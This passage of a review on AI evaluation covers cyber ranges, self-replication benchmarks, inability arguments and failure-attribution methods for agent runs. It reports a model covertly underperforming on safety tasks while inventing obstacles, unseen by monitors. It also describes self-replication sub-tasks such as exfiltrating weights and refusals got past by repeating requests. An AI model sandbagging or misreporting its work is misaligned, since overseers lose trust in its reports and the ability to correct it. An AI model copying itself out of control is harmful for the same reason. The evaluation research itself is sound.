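About a month later, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

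The institute has since built harder ranges. The most difficult, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 finished runs for GPT-6 Astra. Completion rates therefore no longer distinguish the two models, though their median times still differed, at 15.4 and 42.6 hours.

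The institute obtained these results after switching off the safeguards that limit cyberattacks in the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. Other models remain behind. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed about equally well on three new ranges with stronger security, but neither finished the hardest range.

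### Testing only the parts

Testing some abilities in full would be dangerous, so evaluators test only the parts. *RepliBench* (2025), also from the AI Security Institute, does this for self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running there outside human control. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover four areas: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights out of its developer's systems, getting the copy to run on new computers, and keeping it running.

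*RepliBench* counts a task as passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. By this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when only the hardest version of each counted. The models had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running reliably. The study concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time, but might soon pose one if they improved in these areas or had human help. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute reported that success rates on self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

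*Cybench* (2024) was an early cybersecurity benchmark with the same kind of partial credit. It divided 40 tasks from hacking competitions into sub-tasks with checkable answers, because models at the time solved few of the full tasks. It no longer distinguishes between the leading models. Claude Mythos was the first to complete every task, according to *The AI Security Landscape*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.

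### The inability argument

*RepliBench*'s conclusion about the models of 2025 is an example of what can be called an inability argument. The general form is:

1. A certain sub-task is necessary for the dangerous task.
2. The model fails this sub-task when tested.
3. The test drew out the model's full ability.
4. Therefore, the dangerous task is out of the model's reach.

The argument is attractive because evaluators can test a single necessary step instead of staging the whole task, and the model's skill at the other steps doesn't matter. But the conclusion depends on all three premises, and each can be false.

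A sub-task may be necessary only for the route the evaluator had in mind. The institute planted a route for models to find in its earlier ranges. It planted none in Zero Energy, and the two models that solved that range found routes its builders had not intended. If an evaluator had listed the steps of one expected attack and found that the models couldn't do one of them, they might have wrongly concluded that the network was safe. It is safer to assume that a sub-task is necessary when it follows from the definition of the whole task. For instance, a model can't replicate itself without getting a copy to run somewhere.

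Even when a step is necessary, the model may not have to do it alone. In *DrSai*, the model fills in a structured list of settings, and ordinary software turns the list into a working analysis program. When He and colleagues switched off this conversion for DeepSeek-V4-flash, its success rate at generating the program fell to 0% and the later steps failed too. Testing the model without the software would have suggested that it could not complete the analysis. *RepliBench* acknowledges that people can also do steps that the model cannot. Anyone arguing that a model cannot do a task therefore has to specify what tools and help it would have outside the test.

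The second premise is partly statistical. If a model fails ten independent attempts at a sub-task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26% at the 95% confidence level. Even a model with a 5% success rate would succeed at least once in 60 attempts about 95% of the time. Repeated failure is therefore weak evidence of safety if someone could easily try many times and needs to succeed only once. It is stronger evidence if a failed attempt would alert a defender.

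The result also applies only to the version tested. In April 2026, an evaluator could have concluded that Mythos Preview couldn't get past the ordinary computer systems in the Cooling Tower range, which was a necessary step. By May, a newer version of the same model had finished the range three times.

### Scores below a model's ability

The third premise, that the test drew out the model's full ability, can be false for mundane reasons, such as a limit on how much text the model may process and produce. The AI Security Institute gives models 2.5 million tokens for each task in its set of isolated cyber tasks, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks. When the institute removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. On the ranges, the limit is 100 million tokens,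 and the institute expects that a higher one would improve results further.

Refusals can also look like inability. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined isolated cyber tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). The AI Security Institute got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times. Recording each refusal as a failed sub-task would have underestimated the model's ability.

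An open refusal is visible in the record, but a model that appears to attempt the task while doing worse work than it could is harder to detect. In November 2026, OpenAI reported such a case in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. The company gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

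GPT-6 Astra did not disclose that its work was worse. OpenAI's staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, but the company's automated monitors mostly missed this behaviour. The drop in quality was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed about the work, and it grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The company thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

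If the tasks were well matched, the model's ability was the same under both framings, so the score of 10% understates that ability by at least six points. An evaluator who used only the safety framing could not have noticed this. OpenAI's tasks tested research coding, so the gap may be a different size in tests of dangerous abilities. But those tests often involve work that could raise similar ethical doubts, and a model that underperformed on them would appear safer than it is.

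Comparing a model's scores under matched framings partly tests the third premise. A clear gap shows that at least one score is too low, but similar scores don't show that both are accurate, because the model could have held back equally under both framings.

### Why passing every part isn't enough

Success on every sub-task also doesn't mean that a model can do the whole task. The composition gap shows this for short questions, and in longer tasks the evaluator is more likely to leave a necessary step off the list.

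In the showroom, such steps often involved a hand-off from one part of the robot's system to the next. Li and colleagues had an AI judge identify the main cause of each of the 38 failed episodes, and it attributed 11 to faulty hand-offs. In some, the navigation system reported that it had arrived, but the robot couldn't begin the next step from where it stood. In others, the planned route or gesture was reasonable in itself but too difficult for the robot's body to carry out. Separate tests of navigation and movement could easily miss these failures, because each test would start from suitable conditions.

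Cyber evaluations show a similar difference. In May 2026, Mythos Preview solved the institute's six longest isolated tasks on every attempt but finished The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, in only six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 did nearly as well on the isolated tasks but finished the range in only three of ten. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on a broad set of isolated tasks and still often fail to complete a long attack. The comparison can't show that the models failed to combine skills they had, because the isolated tasks weren't the range's 32 steps.

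In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model solved 20 of 22 isolated challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59% on attacks it had to carry out from start to finish. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, since one success in several attempts is an easier standard than an average over all of them.

A complete run on a range is better evidence that a model can do the whole task, because the model has to choose, order and connect the steps itself, but the evidence applies only to the conditions of the test. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model can complete all 32 steps without having to avoid detection. The AI Security Institute therefore would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network.

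## Finding the failed step in the record of a run

A milestone count shows how far a run got, but the step where a run stops may not be the step where it went wrong. Failure attribution means searching the run's record of messages, tool calls and results for the faulty step. This requires no new runs, so a developer can do it for any failure on record. The search is slow for people, and most research since 2025 has tested whether a language model can do it instead.

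### The earliest error and the decisive error

Under the earliest-error rule, the faulty step is the first one that contains a mistake. Wang and colleagues used this rule when counting errors in seeing and reasoning on visual puzzles. The rule is simple to apply, but it can pick out a mistake that the agent later corrected. Under the decisive-error rule, the faulty step is the one whose correction would have turned failure into success.

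Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a formal version of the decisive-error rule. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run τ, replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep the earlier steps, and let the later steps change accordingly. If the resulting run is τ(t), then step t is a decisive error when

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0.

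If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts.

The result depends on how the run continues after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this means every later step is right, correcting the first mistake always leads to success, and the two rules pick the same step. The rules can differ only if the agent continues with its usual strengths and weaknesses.

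In an example from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), several cooperating agents had to count the films that two rankings have in common.

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | WebSurfer, an agent that operates a browser, retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it |
| 16 | Another agent, Assistant, compared the rankings but put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten instead of *Demon Slayer* |
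| 19 | The system answered five, but the correct count is six |

Step 12 is correct, so the earliest error is at step 16. Step 16 is also a decisive error, because correcting it would have produced the right count. But step 19 is decisive too, because changing "five" to "six" there would have made the run succeed. The last step is decisive in almost any failed run that ends with an answer, so the decisive-error rule needs a way to break ties.

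Suppose WebSurfer had opened the wrong ranking at step 8 and replaced it with the right one at step 12. The earliest error would be at step 8, but the decisive error would still be at step 16.

Real records can be harder to judge. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, discuss a run in which human annotators blamed step 4, where WebSurfer brought back a page of search results without extracting anything from it. Bi and colleagues consider that step a reasonable first move and put more weight on steps 11 and 15, where WebSurfer kept clicking on the same page and seeing the same view, even after it received better instructions. The run ended because a content filter blocked a call to the model, so correcting either mistake might not have saved it.

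### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, the first benchmark for the task. It contains 184 records of failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, which were answering questions that require tools such as a web browser. An algorithm designed all but one of the systems, and the records from those systems have at most ten steps. The other 58 records come from Magentic-One, which people designed, and have up to 130 steps.

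Three experts divided the records among themselves and named the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until everyone agreed. The work took about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per record.

The experimenters then had GPT-4o judge the same records in three ways. In the first, it read the whole record at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first apparent mistake. In the third, it repeatedly split the record in half and kept the half that seemed to contain the error. The table shows results averaged over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

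| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole record at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |

The best method for naming the agent did worse than chance at naming the step. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge needs the whole record to compare the agents, but has trouble finding one step in so much text. The best method for naming the step was less than three percentage points above chance.

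The judge was more useful for finding patterns across many failures. On the Magentic-One records, all three methods named WebSurfer most often, as the human annotators did. That could help a developer choose which agent to improve first. However, Bi and colleagues point out that a judge can score well at identifying the responsible agent just by naming one that is often at fault.

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* that GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52% of the short records and 36% of the long ones. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 39% on the long records. The percentages imply test sets of only 63 short and 28 long records, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

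### Breaking the judge's work into parts

Several studies in 2026 tried to improve on a single reading of the record. Bi and colleagues' system, AgentScope, first turns the record into a graph of steps and the dependencies between them. It then runs a separate check for each of ten types of failure. One check has a language model decide whether a tool call fits the purpose stated in the previous step. A final stage chooses one step from the failures these checks find.

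Bi and colleagues tested AgentScope on 303 records they made by introducing errors into successful runs. With GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, it found the right step in 28–31% of the records, compared with 2–4% for a model that read the whole record at once. A judge that read one step at a time came closer to AgentScope. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and no access to the correct answer, the judge reached 17.8% and AgentScope reached 35.0%.

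The test also favoured AgentScope because the introduced errors were of the same ten types that its checks cover. On Who&When, its advantage with GPT-5.1 mostly disappeared. When it wasn't given the correct answer, it matched the step-by-step judge on the short records, at 25.4%, and did slightly worse on the long ones.

Bi and colleagues attribute the disagreement between AgentScope and Who&When's annotators to their different rules for choosing the failed step. They say the annotators generally marked the first mistake, whereas AgentScope selects the failure that best explains the outcome. Many of the supposedly wrong answers they reviewed named later steps in the same chain of events. An accuracy score therefore partly measures whether the judge and the annotators follow the same rule.

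*DeFA* describes a system of the same name that also builds a graph of dependencies, then traces how each suspicious step affected later ones. With the model GLM-5.2, it found the failed step in 52.7% of the Who&When records, compared with 43.5% for the best of seven other methods. When Deng and colleagues removed the traced effects but kept the same list of candidate steps, accuracy fell to 40.2%. Information about a mistake's effects therefore seems to help a judge decide whether the mistake mattered.

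DeFA's list of candidates included the correct step for 83.2% of the records. In about 30% of all the records, then, the system listed the correct step but chose another one, so many of its failures came from deciding between plausible candidates.

### Long records

Accuracy falls as records get longer. In the original Who&When study, all three methods had close to zero accuracy on records of 93 to 130 steps. DeFA found the right step in 17.2% of records with at least 33 steps.

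Irrelevant text seems to be part of the problem. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a filter, DuoTrace, on successful runs so that it could recognise unusual steps. For each failed run, DuoTrace passes the judge only the most unusual 20% of steps and the steps that directly led to them or followed from them.

Across six judging methods on Who&When, the filter raised accuracy by an average of 11.2 points for identifying the agent at fault and 7.7 points for identifying the failed step. GPT-5's step accuracy rose from 16.3% to 29.9%. The filter doesn't determine which step caused the failure, and an unusual step may be harmless. It can also discard an error that looks like normal behaviour.

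### Errors that are easy to spot

Because annotation is slow, some benchmarks create failures with known causes. *ReCast* (2026) describes one, Who&When Pro, which was built by introducing one error into each of many successful runs and keeping the runs that then failed. Each of the 12,326 resulting records is labeled with the step where the error was introduced.

Judges score far higher on these records. When GLM-5.2 read the whole record at once, its step accuracy was 17.9% on Who&When and 69.7% on a sample of 300 text records from Who&When Pro. DeFA scored 52.7% on the former and 80.3% on the latter. Some of the difference is because many of the newer records are short, but the introduced errors may also be easier to recognise.

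Xu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Auditing Failure Attribution* with a simple classifier that scores the wording of each step separately. In one test case, an agent declares a book ready to be put away before it has found the book. Recognising this mistake should require comparing the step with earlier ones, which the classifier can't do. The classifier still found the faulty step in every record from one agent system, where GPT-4.1 found it in 59%, and in 95% of the records from another.

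In that first system, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the introduced error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels learned to rely on this and scored almost 100%. When the experimenters added reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while the scores of judges without such training fell by at most nine. DeFA uses models without this training, so its 80.3% probably doesn't depend on the missing reasoning. That score may still overstate how well DeFA would find errors that agents make on their own.

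Another benchmark, AFTraj, mixes introduced errors with natural ones. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that read only the current step tied at 50.3% overall, but the classifier found 66% of the introduced errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. The two groups of errors also come from different kinds of task, so the source of the error may not be the only reason for the difference.

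### Good evidence for the wrong step

In *Fine-MFA*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can also explain a failure. They collected 270 failed runs by agents that operate computers or simulated robots. In one run, the agent misread a grade of B as an A at step 26, so at step 75 it applied an allowance of 100% instead of 80%. The visible result came at step 83, 57 steps after the misreading, when the agent entered too large an amount.

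Two annotators labelled each run independently, and people settled the differences. They recorded the earliest error that affected the outcome, which excludes mistakes the agent later corrected. The best overall system, GPT-5.6 Sol with tools for searching the record, received the following scores out of 100, which include partial credit and so are not percentages of runs.

| Part of the diagnosis | Score |
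|---|---|
| Citing evidence that supports the diagnosis | 75.7 |
| Locating the source of the error | 39.3 |
| Classifying the error | 35.6 |
| Reconstructing how the error spread | 40.6 |

A judge can therefore cite real and relevant evidence yet blame the wrong step. The record also supported most of the links in the judge's account of how the error spread, but few of them matched the chain of events that the annotators had recorded. A developer who checks only whether the citations are accurate could easily accept a false diagnosis.

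Even a correct diagnosis often isn't enough to fix the run. Zhao and colleagues gave five models the annotators' diagnosis and had them try to recover from the failure. The models succeeded 30.9% of the time when the diagnosis included only the error's location and type, and 31.9% when it also included evidence and consequences.

### Whether the model already holds the answer

Zheng and colleagues investigated whether judges fail because they can't recognise the faulty step or because they don't report it. They studied seven open models with up to 7 billion parameters. As each model read a record, they saved its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, at the end of every step. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to pick out the faulty step from these numbers.

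The probes usually did much better than the models' written answers. With the best prompt, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's written answers identified the faulty step in 14.3% of the short records, while the probe identified it in 47.6%. On the long records, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models hold information about the faulty step that they fail to express.

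The comparison isn't quite fair, because the probe was trained on labelled examples and the prompted model was given none. Xu and Gao's classifier shows how much training on labels can achieve from wording alone. The probe also scores each step using activations from the end of that step, which reflect only the text up to that point. It may detect that a step looks like a mistake, but its score can't establish whether correcting that step would have changed the outcome.

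A second experiment gives better evidence that the models can use this information. Zheng and colleagues identified attention heads (small parts of the model that select which text to draw on) that tended to focus on the faulty step. They then strengthened that step's influence on the parts that produce the answer. The Qwen model's accuracy on short records rose from 14.3% to 30.2%. They used labels to choose the attention heads, but not when running the model on new records.

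The gap may be smaller in stronger models. GPT-5.6 Terra's written answers were more accurate on the short records than any of the probes, and outside researchers can't examine its activations.

### Labels from logged checks

If a simulator records everything that happens, a program can do some of the labelling. *MobileWeave* builds each phone task from a small program, which might read the remarks from a meeting and copy them into a new note. The program also supplies the correct intermediate value and a test of the final state. If the note exists but contains the wrong text, the agent created the note but failed to carry the right value into it. Another rule can detect when an agent is stuck, as WebSurfer was, by checking whether it repeats an action on an unchanged screen.

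Rules like these always give the same record the same label, while a model judge may not. But they can find only failures that someone anticipated. A wrong note also doesn't show whether the agent misread the remarks or forgot them before it reached the other app.

*A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Mind2Act World, a robotics benchmark that logs the stages and events of 30 simulated tasks. Rules and a model judge identify the stage at which an attempt first broke down and attribute the failure to reasoning, physical action or the combination of the two. Every failure receives one of a fixed set of codes, so the researchers can compare the failure patterns of different robots.

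Comparing success rates across types of task provides a separate check on the diagnosis. The strongest agent succeeded in 52.7% of attempts at tasks that mainly need reasoning, 39.0% at tasks that mainly need precise action, and 12.0% at tasks that need both. This suggests the agent has trouble combining the two abilities. But the groups contain different tasks, so the drop isn't a composition gap, and harder reasoning or harder movements may explain some of it.

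### When no single step is at fault

Most of these benchmarks require the judge to name one faulty step per record, but some failures have no single decisive step. Suppose a travel agent program picks the wrong date at step 5 and the wrong city at step 12. If the program otherwise behaves as before, correcting only one of these mistakes still leaves a useless booking, so neither step is decisive.

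A run can also have more than one decisive step. Suppose an agent writes down a wrong figure at step 5 and then skips a check at step 12 that would have caught it. Correcting either step would make the run succeed, so both are decisive, but the tie-break selects only step 5. A developer who counts the labels from many such runs would never learn that the agent skips its checks. Correcting components together, as in the captioning study, could reveal this kind of interaction, which a single label per run cannot record.

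Disagreement between annotators also makes accuracy scores harder to interpret. If two steps are equally good candidates, a judge that names the step the annotators didn't choose is marked wrong. A low score can therefore mean that the judge is poor or that the records have no clear answer.

Judges also depend heavily on what the agent wrote about its own reasoning. When Xu and Gao removed this text from one set of records, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 59% to 15%. But the reasoning a model writes may not be what produced its action. OpenAI's staff saw GPT-6 Astra invent obstacles while doing worse work than it could, and a judge that believed such a record would blame the obstacles for the failure.

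### Testing a diagnosis by running the agent again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that researchers can't distinguish the cause of a failure from something that merely accompanied it by reading a finished record. They want researchers to support a claim about the cause by restoring the run at the suspected point, changing only the suspected cause, and letting the agent continue.

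*DoVer* (2025) applies this idea to systems of cooperating agents by editing a plan or message and resuming the run. It recovered 18–28% of failed runs in one agent framework and 49% of failures on mathematics problems in another. A successful repair supports the diagnosis, but a failed one doesn't refute it, because the agent may be unable to complete the task even after the correction.

An agent may also succeed on a second try by luck. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, account for this by running a control in which the agent repeats its original action from the same point. They continue each version five times and calculate

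causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

Thirteen models tried to repair 62 failed runs by agents that handled refunds, orders and stock for a simulated online shop. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. Five of the runs were not repaired by any model. Those runs may have needed more than one correction, or the models may have missed the right one. The score measures how well a model repairs a run more directly than how well it finds the step that caused the failure, because an action late in the run can sometimes undo an earlier mistake.

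Replaying a run from a saved state can introduce errors if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then continued from the saved copies. The continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases at a tool failure rate of 5%, and in 20 cases at a rate of 20%. The copies looked identical to the original states, but they didn't include the position of the random number generator. Saving that position removed every difference. The final result was the same in all cases, so a researcher who compared only final results would have missed the problem.

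## How sub-tasks are chosen

Isolated tests, substitution experiments and milestone counts all start with a list of sub-tasks. If the list omits a necessary step, the diagnosis can be wrong. Testers can get the list from experts, psychological theories, stronger models or patterns in test results. Another proposal is to derive the list from the network's own computation.

### Expert task analysis

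The most direct approach is to have someone who knows the task write down its steps. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, use hierarchical task analysis, which the psychologists John Annett and Keith Duncan developed in the 1960s for designing training. The analyst states the overall goal, divides it into sub-goals and adds a plan for when to do each one. The analyst can then divide each sub-goal in the same way.

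Annett and Duncan also proposed a rule for when to stop dividing a step. The analyst estimates the probability P that a person will fail at the step and the cost C of that failure, and stops when P × C is acceptably small. In the earlier expense claim example, if people fail to log in 2% of the time and lose a minute each time, the expected loss is about one second per claim. If they attach the wrong receipt 10% of the time and lose an hour each time, the expected loss is six minutes. The analyst would leave logging in as a single step, but divide attaching receipts into finding the file, checking it against the claim and uploading it.

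The rule can mislead a tester who estimates P from human performance, because a network may fail at steps that people find too easy to list. People read the coloured grids of ARC puzzles without effort, so an analyst might list only two sub-tasks, finding the puzzle's rule and applying it. But most of GPT-4o's and LLaVA-1.5's failures on puzzles of this kind began when the model misread the image.

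### Theories of an ability

Some abilities, such as reasoning about other people's beliefs, have no obvious sequence of steps, so testers choose sub-tasks using a theory of what the ability depends on. In the Sally-Anne task, a standard test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the marble has moved.

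To reach that answer by reasoning, a child has to know where Sally left the marble, where it is now and whether Sally saw it move. Psychologists often ask about the marble's first and current locations as control questions. A child who gets these wrong may have lost track of the story, so a wrong final answer isn't good evidence that the child has trouble with false beliefs. A tester can ask a language model the same questions.

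Theories of child development also suggest an order for such tests. Children usually understand that people can want different things before they understand that people can hold false beliefs. A network may not follow this order. The Sally-Anne story, a test of false belief, is so well known that a network may have memorised the answer, and it could then pass the test while failing simpler questions about an unfamiliar story.

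In *Not a Number* (2022), Burnell, Burden and colleagues recommend testing prerequisite skills first. A test of object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist, may require an agent to move to the place where an object is hidden. An agent that navigates badly will fail every item, whatever it understands about hidden objects. The tester should measure the agent's navigation first, then design an object permanence test that requires only navigation the agent can manage. If the agent can't navigate even in easy cases, the object permanence test will be uninformative.

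### Roadmaps written by a stronger model

Expert analysis is slow, so some researchers have a language model divide the task. In OracleLadder, the mathematics test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Thinking writes a roadmap of milestones for each problem. It gives each milestone a description that should make sense alone and specifies the answer format. A program rejects answers in the wrong format and tries to remove milestones that restate the final answer. The process repeats until the roadmap passes every check, including one that requires at least two milestones. This method produced valid roadmaps for 1,024 of 2,000 problems. In the final set, about half of the milestones are key moves in the solution, a quarter set up the problem, and a sixth are direct computations.

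A roadmap can pass these checks and still omit a necessary step. This was the most common fault in the authors' review of 100 failures, recorded in 50 of them, but it was hard to judge. In 16 of the 50, one author thought the roadmap was incomplete, while the other thought it was sufficient and blamed the model. The authors followed a fixed rule and counted these cases as missing steps.

Repairing the roadmaps was also difficult, because the missing step was often close to the final answer. When the team had GPT-5.4 rewrite the faulty roadmaps without restrictions, the tested model solved 44 of 47 problems at some level of help, but every rewritten roadmap contained a milestone with the same answer as the whole problem. When the team excluded such milestones, the model solved only 17 of 45. Some roadmaps may be incomplete because a complete one would reveal the answer.

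### Features of test items

A tester can record what makes each test item difficult and look for patterns in the results, instead of dividing the task into steps. Burnell and colleagues applied this method to the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition in which agents search for rewards in a simulated 3D arena. They used theory to choose which features of the tasks to record. A reward should be harder to reach if it is small, distant or behind the agent, but its colour and whether it is on the left or right shouldn't matter. They recorded these features for 99 simple tasks and compared them with the results of 68 agents.

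The three relevant features improved predictions of each agent's new results. A predictive model that used these features and the agent's identity had an error rate of 20.6%, compared with 33.6% for predictions from the agent's average success rate.

The features also distinguished two agents with similar success rates. Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, while Sparklemotion's failures had no clear relation to reward size and distance. Burnell and colleagues found that Sparklemotion did much better on one side of the arena than on the other. In theory, the side was irrelevant, so testing only the relevant features would have missed this weakness.

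This method has trouble separating the effects of features that vary together. Rewards behind the agent tended to be further away (a correlation of 0.66), so an agent might have failed to reach them because of their direction or their distance. Looking at a few features at a time can also miss failures that depend on a combination of features. For example, rain might impair a self-driving car only when there is also fog and heavy traffic.

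### Demand scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to language tasks in general. Its method, ADeLe, rates each item on 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above, and a rubric defines the levels with examples. The Sally-Anne task might score 4 for reasoning about other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample that five people also rated, its ratings correlated with their consensus at 0.86 on average.

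A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time, counting only items that have no higher demand on any other scale. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the item demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2.

One of the scales, volume, measures how long an item would take a competent person. This helps distinguish long items from items that need more advanced reasoning. Getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, but it takes no more skill with quantities.

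The scales can also be used to check expert labels. By the ADeLe Team's criteria, nine of 14 benchmarks did not properly measure any of the abilities their designers had named.

The main evidence for the scales is that they predict results well. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that predictions for models such as GPT-4o are about 88% accurate on new tasks. The ADeLe Team's chart gives 0.88 for GPT-4o on new items from familiar tasks, but this is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, not its accuracy. For unfamiliar tasks, the figure is 0.85.

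The ADeLe Team found that the initial choice of scales mattered little, as long as testers then built predictive models and selected the most relevant scales. Several sets could therefore predict a model's results about equally well, so good predictions don't show that these 18 scales are the only right ones.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines a demand profile as what a fully competent solver needs to produce a correct answer. A model that takes a shortcut may not need the same things. Unlike a list of steps, a demand profile doesn't give the tester separate questions to ask. A tester can ask a model who directed *Rough Going*, but can't pose a demand such as "logical reasoning" as a question by itself. A low score on a scale indicates a kind of difficulty, but the tester still has to find the step where it occurs.

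### Skill trees

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, describe a way to find the skills in an existing benchmark automatically:

1. A language model writes a short description of the skill that each item tests.
2. Another model converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the items into groups, then divides each group again until only single items remain.
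4. A language model names each group by summarising the groups below it.

In the resulting tree, algebra might branch into basic operations and abstract algebra. EvalTree searches this tree for branches where the tested model does badly. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the items on combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

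A branch counts as a weakness if its score is significantly below a chosen threshold and the same is true of every sub-branch with enough items. The second condition keeps the diagnosis specific. If a model does badly at algebra only because of abstract algebra, the search continues down to abstract algebra.

The number of items limits how far down the search can go. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a branch scores 40%. If the branch has 40 items, a model with a true success rate of 60% would score that low only about 1% of the time. With five items, it would score that low about 32% of the time. Searching many branches also produces some false alarms, and the method corrects for this only through the choice of threshold.

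Zeng and colleagues tested EvalTree on invented results for a hypothetical model whose weaknesses they had chosen, because nobody knows all of a real model's weaknesses. EvalTree identified the weaknesses more precisely and completely than the earlier methods they compared it with. But its tree puts each item in only one branch at each level. If an item needs both trigonometry and counting but is placed under trigonometry, a failure caused by poor counting may appear as a weakness in trigonometry.

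### Factor analysis

Factor analysis starts from a table of many models' scores on many tests and looks for a few hidden quantities that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. It doesn't require any description of the test items. According to the ADeLe Team, one study of language models found three such factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), another found only one, and a third, using a similar method, found two.

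These results can differ because factor analysis detects an ability only if the tested models differ in it. If every model can add, no factor for addition will appear, even if thousands of test items require it. The same is true of an ability that no model has. The factors can therefore change when new models replace old ones. They also depend on the choice of tests, and the study that found two factors used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. These objections hold whether or not the rival method promoted by the ADeLe Team is better.

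A factor can show that models good at one test tend to be good at another. This is weak evidence that the two tests share a step, because models with more training may do better at both.

### Units from the network's own computation

The methods above may divide a task differently from the way the network does. *A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)* (Kaarel, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes working out how the network itself divides tasks. The researcher would measure the "distance" between pairs of tasks and group those that the network handles in similar ways.

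One proposed measure uses worked examples in the prompt. Let acc(B | A) be the model's accuracy on task B after examples of task A, and let ∅ mean no examples. The distance is then

d(A, B) = 1 − [acc(B | A) − acc(B | ∅)] / [acc(B | B) − acc(B | ∅)].

Suppose a model scores 40% on B with no examples, 80% with examples of B, and 70% with examples of A. The examples of A give three-quarters of the improvement that examples of B give, so the distance is 0.25. Other proposed measures compare the network's activations on the two tasks, or disable parts of the network and compare how much performance drops on each task.

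In practice, a researcher specifies a task by choosing a dataset of examples. *A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)* warns that the dataset may not be a natural unit for the model, and says this is plausibly the normal case. The dataset might mix inputs that the model handles differently, or leave out some that it handles in the same way. For example, a tester could treat "name the director" as one sub-task even though the model does it in two ways, recalling the directors of famous films from memory and finding the directors of obscure films in the supplied passages.

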